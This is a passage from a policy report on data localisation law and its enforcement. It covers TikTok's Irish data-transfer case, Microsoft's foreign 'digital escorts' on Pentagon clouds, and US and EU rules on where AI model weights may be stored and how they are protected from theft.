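- data centres in Europe, including sites in Ireland and Norway;
- controls on which data employees outside Europe can read;
- pseudonymisation, which replaces details that identify a person with codes;
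- monitoring by NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company.

Staff in China can still read some data. TikTok divides this into data it needs to run the app globally, data anyone can see on the app, and statistics about groups of users. It calls all of this "less confidential" and says pseudonymisation prevents anyone from working out which European user it belongs to.

NCC Group's job is to check that these protections keep working and to monitor the data flowing in and out of the enclave. It has also tested whether the pseudonymised data could be traced back to individual users. Its global director of privacy, Stephen Bailey, gave evidence for TikTok in the High Court. He considered several scenarios put forward by the DPC's expert on Chinese law and concluded that users could not be identified in any of them.

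TikTok appointed NCC Group and pays for its work. This is normal for a security audit, and NCC Group has a reputation to protect, but it also has a commercial reason to keep TikTok as a client. A professor of IT security concluded that NCC Group's method of testing the pseudonymisation was appropriate and followed good industry practice. TikTok submitted that opinion too, so it does not count as an independent check.

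The public can learn little about NCC Group's findings from the Irish case. Mulcahy summarised its evidence in a few sentences, and for that hearing he protected all information TikTok had marked as commercially sensitive. The DPC blacked out passages about Project Clover in the published version of its decision. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the controls could help an attacker. But without figures on how many transfers NCC Group checked or flagged, an outsider cannot judge how likely the firm is to catch a mistake.

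OnCall illustrates a likely gap in monitoring. A monitor at the boundary of an enclave can record that an employee in China opened a file, which the employee may have had permission to do. If the employee then types part of the file into a helpdesk on another system, the monitor will detect the copy only if it also covers that system. TikTok says its monitoring did find the data, which is encouraging, but the discovery came about two years after the company began Project Clover.

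The DPC objected on different grounds, concluding that the new protections did not stop the Chinese authorities from obtaining data that employees in China could read in plain text. NCC Group can check that only approved staff open a file, but it cannot prevent a government from pressuring those staff. The High Court later criticised the DPC for rejecting the protections without properly explaining why, so the value of Project Clover under EU law remains unsettled.

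The DPC also asked a cybersecurity consultant, Paul Hunton, for an opinion during the court case. He said that TikTok had not provided enough detail to assess the risks. TikTok's expert replied that the documents met the industry's usual standard. Mulcahy did not admit Hunton's report as evidence, because the DPC had not relied on such reasons in its decision. A regulator that wants to challenge a company's technical evidence is therefore better off hiring its own expert during the inquiry.

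### Five years of proceedings

TikTok appealed in May 2025. Under Irish law, the appeal automatically suspended its duty to pay the fines. In July it also won permission to argue in a separate case that the law behind the DPC's decision is unconstitutional, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025).

In November 2025, Mulcahy paused the order to stop the transfers, which had not been suspended automatically. He thought TikTok would otherwise suffer large losses that it could probably never recover, while a short delay posed limited risk to users. TikTok had presented uncontested evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for its European data. Mulcahy also inferred from the length of the inquiry and the DPC's decision not to use the GDPR's emergency procedure that the DPC had not considered the matter especially urgent. He required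 TikTok to tell all its users about the decision in clear language.

The DPC took the dispute over the pause to Ireland's Supreme Court, but RTÉ reported that the court kept the pause in place on 30 April 2026. It did so despite what *Raising the Bar*, a briefing by the law firm Matheson, calls a strong initial presumption in favour of carrying out regulators' decisions. By then the High Court had heard the main appeal, in which neither side disputed that staff in China could access some European data, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

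On 3 June 2026, Mulcahy (2026), in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, upheld both of the DPC's findings against TikTok but cancelled the orders about the transfers and told the DPC to reconsider them. According to Arthur Cox, he found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider TikTok's third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to give its reasons for concluding that Project Clover made no difference to the orders.

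TikTok could therefore keep transferring data to China, Newman (2026) reported in *Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures*. The ruling left the €530 million fine in place, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. The court then dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June (Mulcahy (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner [Administrative Fines]*). The same day, The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reported that the DPC would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions.

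Nearly five years after the inquiry began, the transfers had not stopped, whereas the Reserve Bank of India's ban on new Mastercard customers took effect eight days after it was announced. Long appeals also weaken fines as a deterrent. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the DPC had fined companies about €4.5 billion in total but had received barely €20 million, because a court has to confirm each fine before the company must pay.

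Courts have good reason to examine a decision that could cost a company billions, and in TikTok's case they found mistakes. But companies replace their AI models every few months, so if a rule on where a model runs were enforced this slowly, most of the models in question would be out of use before the case ended.

### Meta and Uber

European regulators have also imposed two large fines for transferring data to the United States. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion over Facebook users' data, more than it fined TikTok (The Irish Times, *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog*, 2025). In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million over data about its European drivers.

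Meta did not dispute that it was sending the data. During the investigation that led to Schrems II, Facebook's Irish company had explained that it transferred much of its users' data to its American parent under the standard clauses. The argument was about whether those clauses and Meta's extra measures adequately protected the data from US surveillance.

Uber accepted that drivers' data reached the United States but denied that this was a "transfer" in the legal sense. It argued that drivers gave their data directly to the American company through the app, and that the GDPR already applied to that company. The Dutch authority disagreed and fined Uber for more than two years in which the company had used neither the standard clauses nor another valid safeguard.

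Transfers to the United States have since become easier. In July 2023 the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, for American companies that sign up to its rules. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed to the Court of Justice.

### Did anyone check where the data was?

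None of these regulators appears to have based its case on its own measurement of where the data was. Meta and Uber both accepted that the data went to the United States, so there was little need to measure it. The DPC's account of the main stages of its TikTok inquiry lists letters, legal assessments and expert reports, but no server inspection. The French regulator examined TikTok's app and website online before asking the DPC to investigate, which seems to be the closest any of them came to a technical test.

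One reason is that a European regulator cannot simply inspect a data centre in China. The GDPR states that regulators may be unable to investigate activities outside their borders. The DPC could have tested TikTok's connections from Europe, but this would probably have led it to the company's main servers, whose location TikTok had described correctly. To find the data in OnCall, the regulator would have needed to know that the helpdesk existed and to search the text that staff had typed into it.

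The DPC therefore depended on TikTok to report both the remote access and the storage. The GDPR gives companies some reason to report such things, because a regulator setting a fine must consider how it learned of the breach, including whether the company reported it. A rule on AI models could include a similar incentive, which would be most useful with companies that look for their own mistakes. It would do little to expose a company deliberately hiding a copy of a model, since that company could expect to avoid a fine by keeping quiet.

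## Microsoft's government clouds and access from abroad

The US Defense Department requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft broke that rule. But for nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the systems that held the data. A related worry for European public bodies that use Microsoft's cloud is that their data may stay in Europe while the company that controls it is subject to American courts.

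### What the Pentagon's contracts required

The storage rule is in a standard contract clause in the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023). A supplier must keep all government data within US territory unless the data is on the Pentagon's own premises or an official approves another location in writing.

The clause deals with access separately. Suppliers may use the data only as the contract authorises. They must report any outside demand for it, including a warrant, and must admit officials who want to inspect a site or speak to staff. The restriction on nationality comes from the department's cloud security guide, which the clause makes binding, rather than from the clause itself. Only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents could work with the most sensitive data. "No Foreign persons may have such access," according to the department's requirements,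 as quoted in July 2025 by ProPublica, the American non-profit newsroom that exposed Microsoft's practice.

### How the escorts worked

Microsoft relied on engineers in India, China and the European Union, and the citizenship rule would have shut them out. Pentagon officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the service too expensive. The company instead used Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter commands for engineers who had none. A typical job went like this:

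1. An engineer in China files a ticket to take on a repair.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly describes the task, such as updating a firewall, and sends the commands.
4. The escort pastes the commands into the federal system.

The engineer never logged in, and the data could stay on American servers. But the engineer decided what the commands would do, and the escort often could not judge them. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts "would have no idea" if someone ran a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh". Insight Global, a staffing firm, advertised the escort job with pay starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a clearance, but technical skills were only a bonus. One of the firm's escorts told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges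 a month with Microsoft staff in China.

Guidelines from the US standards agency NIST already called for uncleared workers to be escorted during on-site maintenance by people who were both cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts had the clearances, but several insiders said many lacked the technical knowledge.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It also cited training for escorts, automated code reviews and an internal check called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews a request. It would not explain Lockbox in detail. Erickson thought foreign engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said audit logs and other controls left minimal risk.

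These safeguards probably work well against mistakes, but they are weaker against a skilled spy, because a log can record a command without anyone understanding its purpose. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer abused the arrangement, but the same weakness would make abuse hard to find.

### What officials knew

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025 and found the relevant paragraphs two thirds of the way through its 125 pages. Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would provide "escorted access" to "non-screened personnel". It did not say that some of those personnel were foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors, and the plan did not mention China.

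The description was accurate but incomplete, and an official who knew the citizenship rule could easily have thought it referred to Americans waiting for a background check. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's IT, accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of the escorts and called it a case of "not asking the perfect question".

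An outside assessor, Kratos, was supposed to provide another check. Microsoft chose and paid the firm, as the government's process allows, much as payment companies in India hired their own auditors. Microsoft said it had shown the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company documents its security controls accurately. It did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign. A former Microsoft employee alleged that companies were paying for the result they wanted, which Kratos vehemently denied.

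People inside the programme had raised concerns earlier. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others under oath, then closed the case that August and referred it to management. When ProPublica called the following year, a DISA spokesperson could not at first find anyone who had heard of escorts.

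Senior officials learned of the practice from workers who spoke to reporters after their complaints through official channels had led nowhere, not from an audit or inspection. With AI models, a few engineers may be the only people who know how a system really runs, so a protected way to report such practices could be as useful as another annual audit.

### What the Pentagon and Congress changed

Washington Examiner's *Tom Cotton calls on DOD to bar foreigners from access to Pentagon* reports that on 18 July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that China would no longer be involved in the department's cloud services, and that Microsoft confirmed its teams there would stop supporting them. In August Hegseth sent Microsoft a "letter of concern", which is milder than a notice that can lead to a contract being ended. He also ordered a new outside audit and an investigation into whether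 the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. ProPublica reported that Hegseth acknowledged Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules". The department therefore had to change those rules as well as Microsoft's practices.

New requirements followed in September, which ProPublica summarised:

- Only staff from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
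- Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are opening to someone else.
- Logs must identify the escort and the escorted person, give their countries of origin, and record each command and changed setting.

Congress then put the ban into the annual defence law, which President Trump signed in December. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes section 1692 as barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries from direct or indirect access, even under an American's supervision. The Pentagon must also review its existing cloud contracts. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes the ban as covering anyone based in such countries. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be barred under the first description but not the second, so a rule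 on access needs to specify whether it applies by citizenship, location or both.

Under the September rules, an engineer in India could still work through a qualified escort. The law required the Pentagon to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and yearly for three years after that. At the end of 2025, ProPublica asked the department about the investigation and the audit, and it did not respond, according to The Fulcrum's reprint of the article.

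ProPublica found that Microsoft also used similar escorts in a cloud for civilian agencies, whose users had included the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

The European dispute began in 2013, when American prosecutors in a drugs investigation obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to a data centre in Ireland. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so the search would take place there.

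A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because the 1986 law behind the warrant did not apply abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but in March 2018, before the justices ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers data held abroad. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot.

American officials other than prosecutors can demand data. The French Sénat also lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs surveillance for intelligence purposes, among the laws that can compel a provider to disclose data held outside the United States.

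### Microsoft's testimony in France

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard testimony from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and a colleague, as scheduled in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025). According to heise online, the senators wanted a guarantee that data Microsoft received through UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls, would be protected from US demands. Carniaux declined to give one. ActuIA quoted the company's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

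This admission about American law was not evidence that French data had reached the US government, and Microsoft says that none has. Its French president, Corine de Bilbao, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath in May 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. She said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to challenging every demand in court, and that it informs the customer and does not hand over customers' encryption keys. She also noted that a 2023 EU regulation lets European authorities order cloud providers to produce evidence wherever it is stored. France and its neighbours therefore claim a power similar to the one in American law.

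Outsiders cannot fully check the claim that Microsoft has never disclosed such data, because intelligence demands may be secret. When the same inquiry asked about FISA, Google's representative said that US rules prevented the company from giving details, so its transparency report gave only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500 (Assemblée nationale). Microsoft says it would contest FISA demands too. Microsoft's record is some reassurance about ordinary criminal cases, but a government planning for a serious dispute with Washington has to consider possible future orders.

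The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, also raised the risk to witnesses of testifying, saying that Microsoft had dismissed an employee who had testified to the Senate days earlier. De Bilbao took this to mean Carniaux and answered that his departure had nothing to do with the hearing.

### Scottish police and the problem of support staff

British law restricts sending police data abroad, but Scottish police bodies could not establish where Microsoft would process theirs. Microsoft said it could not guarantee that data in a digital evidence system on its public cloud would remain in the UK, according to correspondence that the Scottish Police Authority released under freedom of information law in 2024. In 2025, Microsoft declined to give the police full details of how and where it would process their data in Office 365, citing commercial confidentiality.

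A large cloud company has practical reasons to allow access from abroad. It may offer support around the clock by passing work between countries, so an engineer on another continent may pick up a case overnight that was opened in Glasgow. But a customer that is legally responsible for its data cannot rely only on a promise about the main storage site, particularly since regulators can treat remote access as a transfer, as Ireland's did with TikTok.

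### Certifying who controls a cloud

France has tried to address foreign control directly through SecNumCloud, a qualification that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to services fit for sensitive data. The criteria cover ownership as well as security. Google Cloud's representative told the 2026 inquiry that his company could not qualify because the company and its capital were American.

American companies have responded by supplying technology to French operators:

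- Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created, runs Microsoft's technology. Microsoft says that it has no shares in Bleu and no operational control, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from its own public cloud.
- S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs Google's. Google has an observer's seat without a vote or veto. S3NS received the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025, after five years of work, for infrastructure, platforms and containers but not for ready-made applications such as office software.

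This arrangement addresses both a US court order and an engineer logging in from abroad, but the French operator still depends on American software and future updates to it. According to Google's representative, ANSSI has said that no entirely French offer exists.

Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data and its processing within the EU and four neighbouring countries. Microsoft also sells versions of its cloud, including for AI models, that run fully disconnected from its network. These give customers much more protection against remote access than the Data Boundary, which is mainly a promise about location.

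The European Commission took a broader approach in its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, which it wrote for its own purchases and which does not bind private customers. The framework scores a service on eight subjects, including ownership, exposure to foreign law, control of data, the staff who operate the service, and its supply chain. A supplier must reach a minimum level on each, so a data centre in Europe cannot by itself make up for a foreign owner. Google's representative said the Commission has since selected S3NS, as part of a consortium, for its sensitive needs.

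France may also extend the state's protections for sensitive cloud data to local authorities under a bill that the Senate has passed, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, Latombe's working document as the bill's rapporteur in the National Assembly.

### People elsewhere can change or copy a model

A developer could keep a model's weights in an approved building in Frankfurt and still control the model from Seattle. Engineers in Seattle could change who may use the model, switch off a safety filter, or have the system send a copy of the weights abroad. They could also install new weights, so an inspector who had matched the file to a registered model last month would be wrong about which model was running.

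An escort would struggle to prevent this because the software that serves a frontier model is complicated, and a command that appears to repair it might also create a way to send data out of the building. The Pentagon's September rules offer a better starting point because they provide for a log that investigators can examine, listing every command with the name and country of the person behind it. The operator could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after each session. This would show whether the weights had been replaced but not whether they had been copied, so the site would also need strict limits on how much data can leave.

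Banning all foreign involvement is probably unrealistic. While defending Microsoft's global workforce, Crowley asked a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on a product from another supplier, such as IBM, and the official could not say. AI systems also rely on software written in many countries. A workable rule might let local staff test and install foreign code while forbidding anyone abroad from giving live commands, though testing could still miss hidden flaws.

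Section 1513 of the same 2025 defence law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders a security framework for AI models that the Pentagon buys. The framework must cover model weights, theft and insider threats, and it will bind contractors who store or host the models. The section does not specify where the weights must be or which nationalities may work on them. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), in *CMMC for AI?*, note that it sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, due by 16 June 2026. The framework is to extend the Pentagon's existing security programme for contractors, which began with a law for the 2020 fiscal year and was not finalised until autumn 2025.

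## Law that has reached model weights

The Pentagon's rules mostly concern who may work on a system. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, adopted a rule on where the weights of advanced AI models could go. BIS never enforced the rule and removed the controls on weights in November 2026. European law affects weights less directly. An EU code asks AI companies to record where they keep weights, and regulators and courts have begun to decide whether weights contain personal data or copies of copyrighted works.

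### What the US rule covered

Export controls work from a list of goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination needs a licence unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added number 4E091 for the "parameters" of advanced AI models, meaning the weights and any other values a model learns in training. A model fell under 4E091 if it met two conditions:

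- Its developer had not published the weights.
- Its training took 10^26 or more computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, counted towards the total. Collecting and preparing the data did not.

The licence requirement applied to every country. BIS reasoned that rivals can often copy a model's design, but cannot produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. A single theft would be hard to contain, because the thieves could copy the weights and send them anywhere immediately.

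The rule also covered models made abroad. If a developer in Paris trained a large enough model on chips subject to US controls, as most advanced AI chips are, the weights came under US export law. They remained covered after fine-tuning or after quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. India's central bank similarly restricted altered data when it told WhatsApp not to keep payment data abroad in hashed or encrypted form.

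Under the BIS rule, a customer in any country could still use a covered model through an app or a programming interface, because the rule focused on "the physical locations of model weights" and of large groups of chips.

It also did little to restrict foreign employees' access to the weights. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the licence requirement for such exports when the employer was based in the United States or in certain allied countries. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company could therefore work with the weights in California without a licence, even though the company could not send the same file to Shanghai.

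BIS warned cloud companies that if they trained a covered model for a firm with a parent outside the allied countries, there was a substantial risk that the weights would later leave the United States. It told them to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model, and said that a cloud company could share responsibility for an illegal export.

### The exemption for open weights

Developers could publish the weights of any model, however large, without a licence. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups use open weights to study safety, for example, and small companies have built leading translation tools with them.

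A company could also train published weights further and keep the result private. The rule did not cover the new model if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

The licence exemption also covered a closed model once an open model was at least as capable, since BIS saw no reason for anyone to steal weights weaker than those available for free. Developers could use official guidance to decide for themselves whether a model qualified, or ask BIS to classify it.

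Oddly, under the exemption for published weights, a developer that could not send its weights to one company in Brazil could still publish them for everyone, including people in China. But a location rule can do little about a published model, because anyone may already have a copy. The exemption's main weakness was that it depended on open models remaining less capable than closed ones. BIS promised only to monitor the risks and reconsider the exemption.

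### Companies from allied countries

BIS named 18 places where it trusted both the government's controls and the local industry. Twelve are in Europe, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company based in one of the 18, or in the United States, could receive covered weights without a licence. If the company had a parent, the parent also had to be headquartered in one of these places.

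The text of the exception, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, let such companies hold the weights almost anywhere. They could not hold them in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and every site had to meet security conditions. The outcome depended on the combination of owner and place:

| Who would hold the weights, and where | What the January 2025 rule required |
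|---|---|
| A US cloud company, in Brazil | No licence, if the site was secure enough |
| A Brazilian company, in Brazil | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| A Brazilian company, in France | A licence, which BIS would normally grant |
| A US cloud company, in China | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

BIS could therefore have given opposite treatment to two data centres on the same street in São Paulo if they had different owners. Most data localisation laws would treat them alike, since both are in Brazil. BIS considered ownership because it wanted to prevent theft and diversion, and it expected to have more influence over an American or allied company. France's SecNumCloud qualification also has ownership rules, but they are meant to prevent American control.

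### Security conditions for storing weights abroad

The conditions were part of a longer set of guidelines for validated end users, which are data centre companies that BIS approved in advance. According to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a company relying on the allied exception had to meet three paragraphs of the guidelines, whether or not it had that approval.

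Paragraph 14 required the site to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to prepare for an attempt to seize the chips.

Paragraph 15 required the company to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to them. If someone could use an interface to extract the weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface, such as one for sending prompts and receiving answers.

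To illustrate the six-month test, suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a connection that carries roughly 63,000 bytes a second could transmit the whole file in that time. If a chatbot sends each user 100 bytes of text a second, about 630 simultaneous users would reach that rate. Almost any busy commercial service would therefore have needed the narrower kind of interface.

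Paragraph 18 required the company to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. Anyone who had worked for a private Chinese company needed extra vetting.

These conditions addressed theft, which residency laws for ordinary data often neglect. Requiring a file to be kept in an approved place does little good if thieves can easily copy it from there. But a limit on outgoing data works only on connections the company knows about.

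### What evidence BIS would have had

Each year, an outside assessor accredited by the federal cloud security programme had to attest that a site met the conditions in paragraph 14, and the company had to make the attestation available to BIS. Kratos, which Microsoft chose and paid to assess its government cloud, has that accreditation.

BIS would have known much more about chips than about weights. Validated companies had to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had at each site and any they had lost or resold. They had to keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of their records and buildings. The guidelines limited where these companies could store covered weights but did not require a similar inventory of copies.

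For companies using the allied exception, the gap was wider. Under the terms reproduced in the eCFR, a company that received chips had to sign a certificate, which had to go to BIS if the order was large. Neither duty applied to weights. A US developer could have decided that the exception applied and sent its model to a data centre in Brazil without telling BIS, as long as the site met the conditions.

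The rule was in effect an exclusivity rule, because it allowed weights only in approved places. But as with India's payment data rule, most of the evidence it required was about those places rather than about copies elsewhere.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. Industry and several US allies objected to its effects. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would formally rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS (2025) gave the rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda a new title beginning with "Rescinding".

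The text nevertheless stayed in the federal code for another 18 months. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the code, still contained the allied exception for weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies could not tell in the meantime whether the parts of the rule that put earlier BIS guidance into law still applied.

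On 19 November 2026, BIS removed 4E091, the US export control list's entry for AI model weights, along with several licence exceptions. General restrictions, such as those on sanctioned organisations and foreign militaries, can still apply to exports of all kinds, including weights. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips made abroad with US technology.

The rule therefore left no record of enforcement. BIS never had to investigate model weights stored in the wrong place, and no developer had to show that it had kept its weights where the rule allowed. The rule's text, particularly its limits on outgoing data, remains useful to anyone drafting a similar law, but nobody knows whether BIS could have caught a company that ignored the rule.

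### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The regulation that removed 4E091 also introduced a new control on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the control is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them in a country such as Malaysia.

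Export controls did not previously cover such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the Washington law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. In the new rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

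A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain foreign-linked companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

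Several details make the control harder to avoid:

- It counts capacity across "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system.
- It applies if a data centre changes its use later and begins serving such customers above the threshold.
- It still covers a chip after someone has built it into a foreign product.
- Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or may face restrictions on future exports.

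The new rule's test is who uses the chips. A data centre in Malaysia may hold a Chinese company's weights without reaching the threshold. It may also cross the threshold if the customer uses the chips for something else and stores no weights there permanently. The rule does not keep an American company's weights out of any particular country either.

BIS still regulates chips by destination. The November rule restored licence requirements for many countries and added them for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US can avoid the added requirement in those five countries if they meet reporting conditions. Bills in Congress and a tracking tool from Nvidia also deal with chip location.

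Checking whom a data centre serves requires different evidence from checking where a file is stored. An official would look at contracts, payments, company ownership and how much computing each customer used. Data centres already keep much of this information for billing, whereas copying a file need not leave a billing record. A customer can still hide behind a shell company or a reseller, so the evidence is only as reliable as the data centre's checks on its customers.

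A company might also spread its work over several unlinked data centres and stay below the threshold at each, since their capacity would not seem to count together as Morrison Foerster describes the rule. This would be awkward for training one large model, which needs chips that exchange data quickly, but inference is easier to divide between sites.

4E091 was mainly meant to keep the best closed models from being stolen or diverted, while the new control is meant to limit how much computing Chinese companies can use. That limit may be easier to enforce, but enforcing it would not protect a model's weights from theft.

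### Models below the old threshold

4E091 identified dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them, so it would not have covered a model that became dangerous with less computing. It would not have stopped a developer from storing such a model's weights in the countries where BIS most feared theft.

BIS had chosen computing power as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. It cited research showing that models of the same design perform better when trained with more computing, but designs and training methods have changed. BIS itself noted that developers of closed models had used private advances in algorithms to get more capability from the same amount of computing. If a new method cuts the operations needed to train an equally capable model by two thirds, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes about 3.3 × 10^25 and no longer falls under the rule, though it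 is just as dangerous.

The rule had no automatic way to lower its threshold to cover such a model. Its only automatic adjustment exempted more closed models as open ones improved. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available, so it could have lowered or replaced the threshold, but it would have had to do so quickly and repeatedly.

Outsiders can only estimate how many operations a developer used to train a closed model unless the developer discloses the number. A government that wants to control where weights are kept must first establish which weights its rule covers, and it may depend on the developer for that as much as for the weights' location.

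A threshold based on the amount of computing used in training still has advantages. Developers plan the number of operations before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply. Test results come later and are easier to dispute. A lower threshold would have covered more models, including some that pose little danger.

### The EU's record of where weights are stored

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then has extra duties, including adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, and Meta declined.

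An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter calls for companies to account for all stored copies of "unreleased model parameters" through a "secure internal registry" of the devices and locations that hold them. It also calls for companies to encrypt stored weights and to stop people from copying them to devices the companies don't manage.

The scope is narrower than it may seem:

- It covers only models with systemic risk, and only companies that have signed that chapter.
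- It does not cover weights that a company has released to the public. A closed model is also exempt from the code's security commitment if an openly available model is more capable, much as under the American rule.
- A company may use a different safeguard if it achieves the same objective.
- The code doesn't say where the weights should be. A registry listing only sites in the United States would satisfy it.

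The registry belongs to the company, which does not have to publish it or file it with a regulator. The code gives customers and national governments no right to inspect it. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can request documents and information under the AI Act, possibly including the registry. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that fails to comply with such a request or supplies misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

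Such a registry cannot prove that no other copies exist, but it could make hiding one much riskier for the company. If an employee reported that the weights were on a server in Singapore that the registry didn't list, the AI Office would know that either the registry was wrong or the company had lost control of a copy. It would not need to trace how the file got there.

The registry could be hard to keep accurate for a heavily used model. A cloud service may add and remove machines every hour, and each one that runs the model has the weights in its memory. A regulator that wanted to use the registry as evidence would have to decide whether the company must list these temporary copies and how quickly it must update the registry.

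### Weights as personal data

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, could affect where model weights are kept, even though it doesn't mention them. If a model's weights contain personal data, sending them out of the European Economic Area counts as a transfer, and the developer needs a legal basis for it, such as the standard clauses that TikTok used.

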